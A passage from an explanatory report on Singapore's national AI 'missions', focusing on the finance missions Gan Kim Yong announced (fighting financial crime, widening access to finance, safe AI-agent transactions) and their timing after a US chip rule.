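The missions are the biggest change. They partly reverse the shift "from projects to systems", because the government is again picking sectors, including finance, healthcare and transport, which were also on its 2019 list. The missions differ from the earlier effort in scale, and they can draw on more than six years of further work on talent, data and computing.

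Finance shows how a mission is supposed to work. In November Gan Kim Yong, the deputy prime minister, set out three missions: fighting financial crime, widening access to finance, and making transactions by AI agents safe. He said money stolen in a scam can pass through several banks within minutes, and no bank can stop it if each sees only its own part of the chain. *Singapore unveils national AI missions for finance amid US chip restrictions* (Low, 2026) describes a plan to connect information across the financial system, test promising tools and deploy more widely the ones that work. The method resembles the "deployment loop" of 2019, but Gan presented it two days after the American chip rule, while his officials were still asking Washington how the rule would work.
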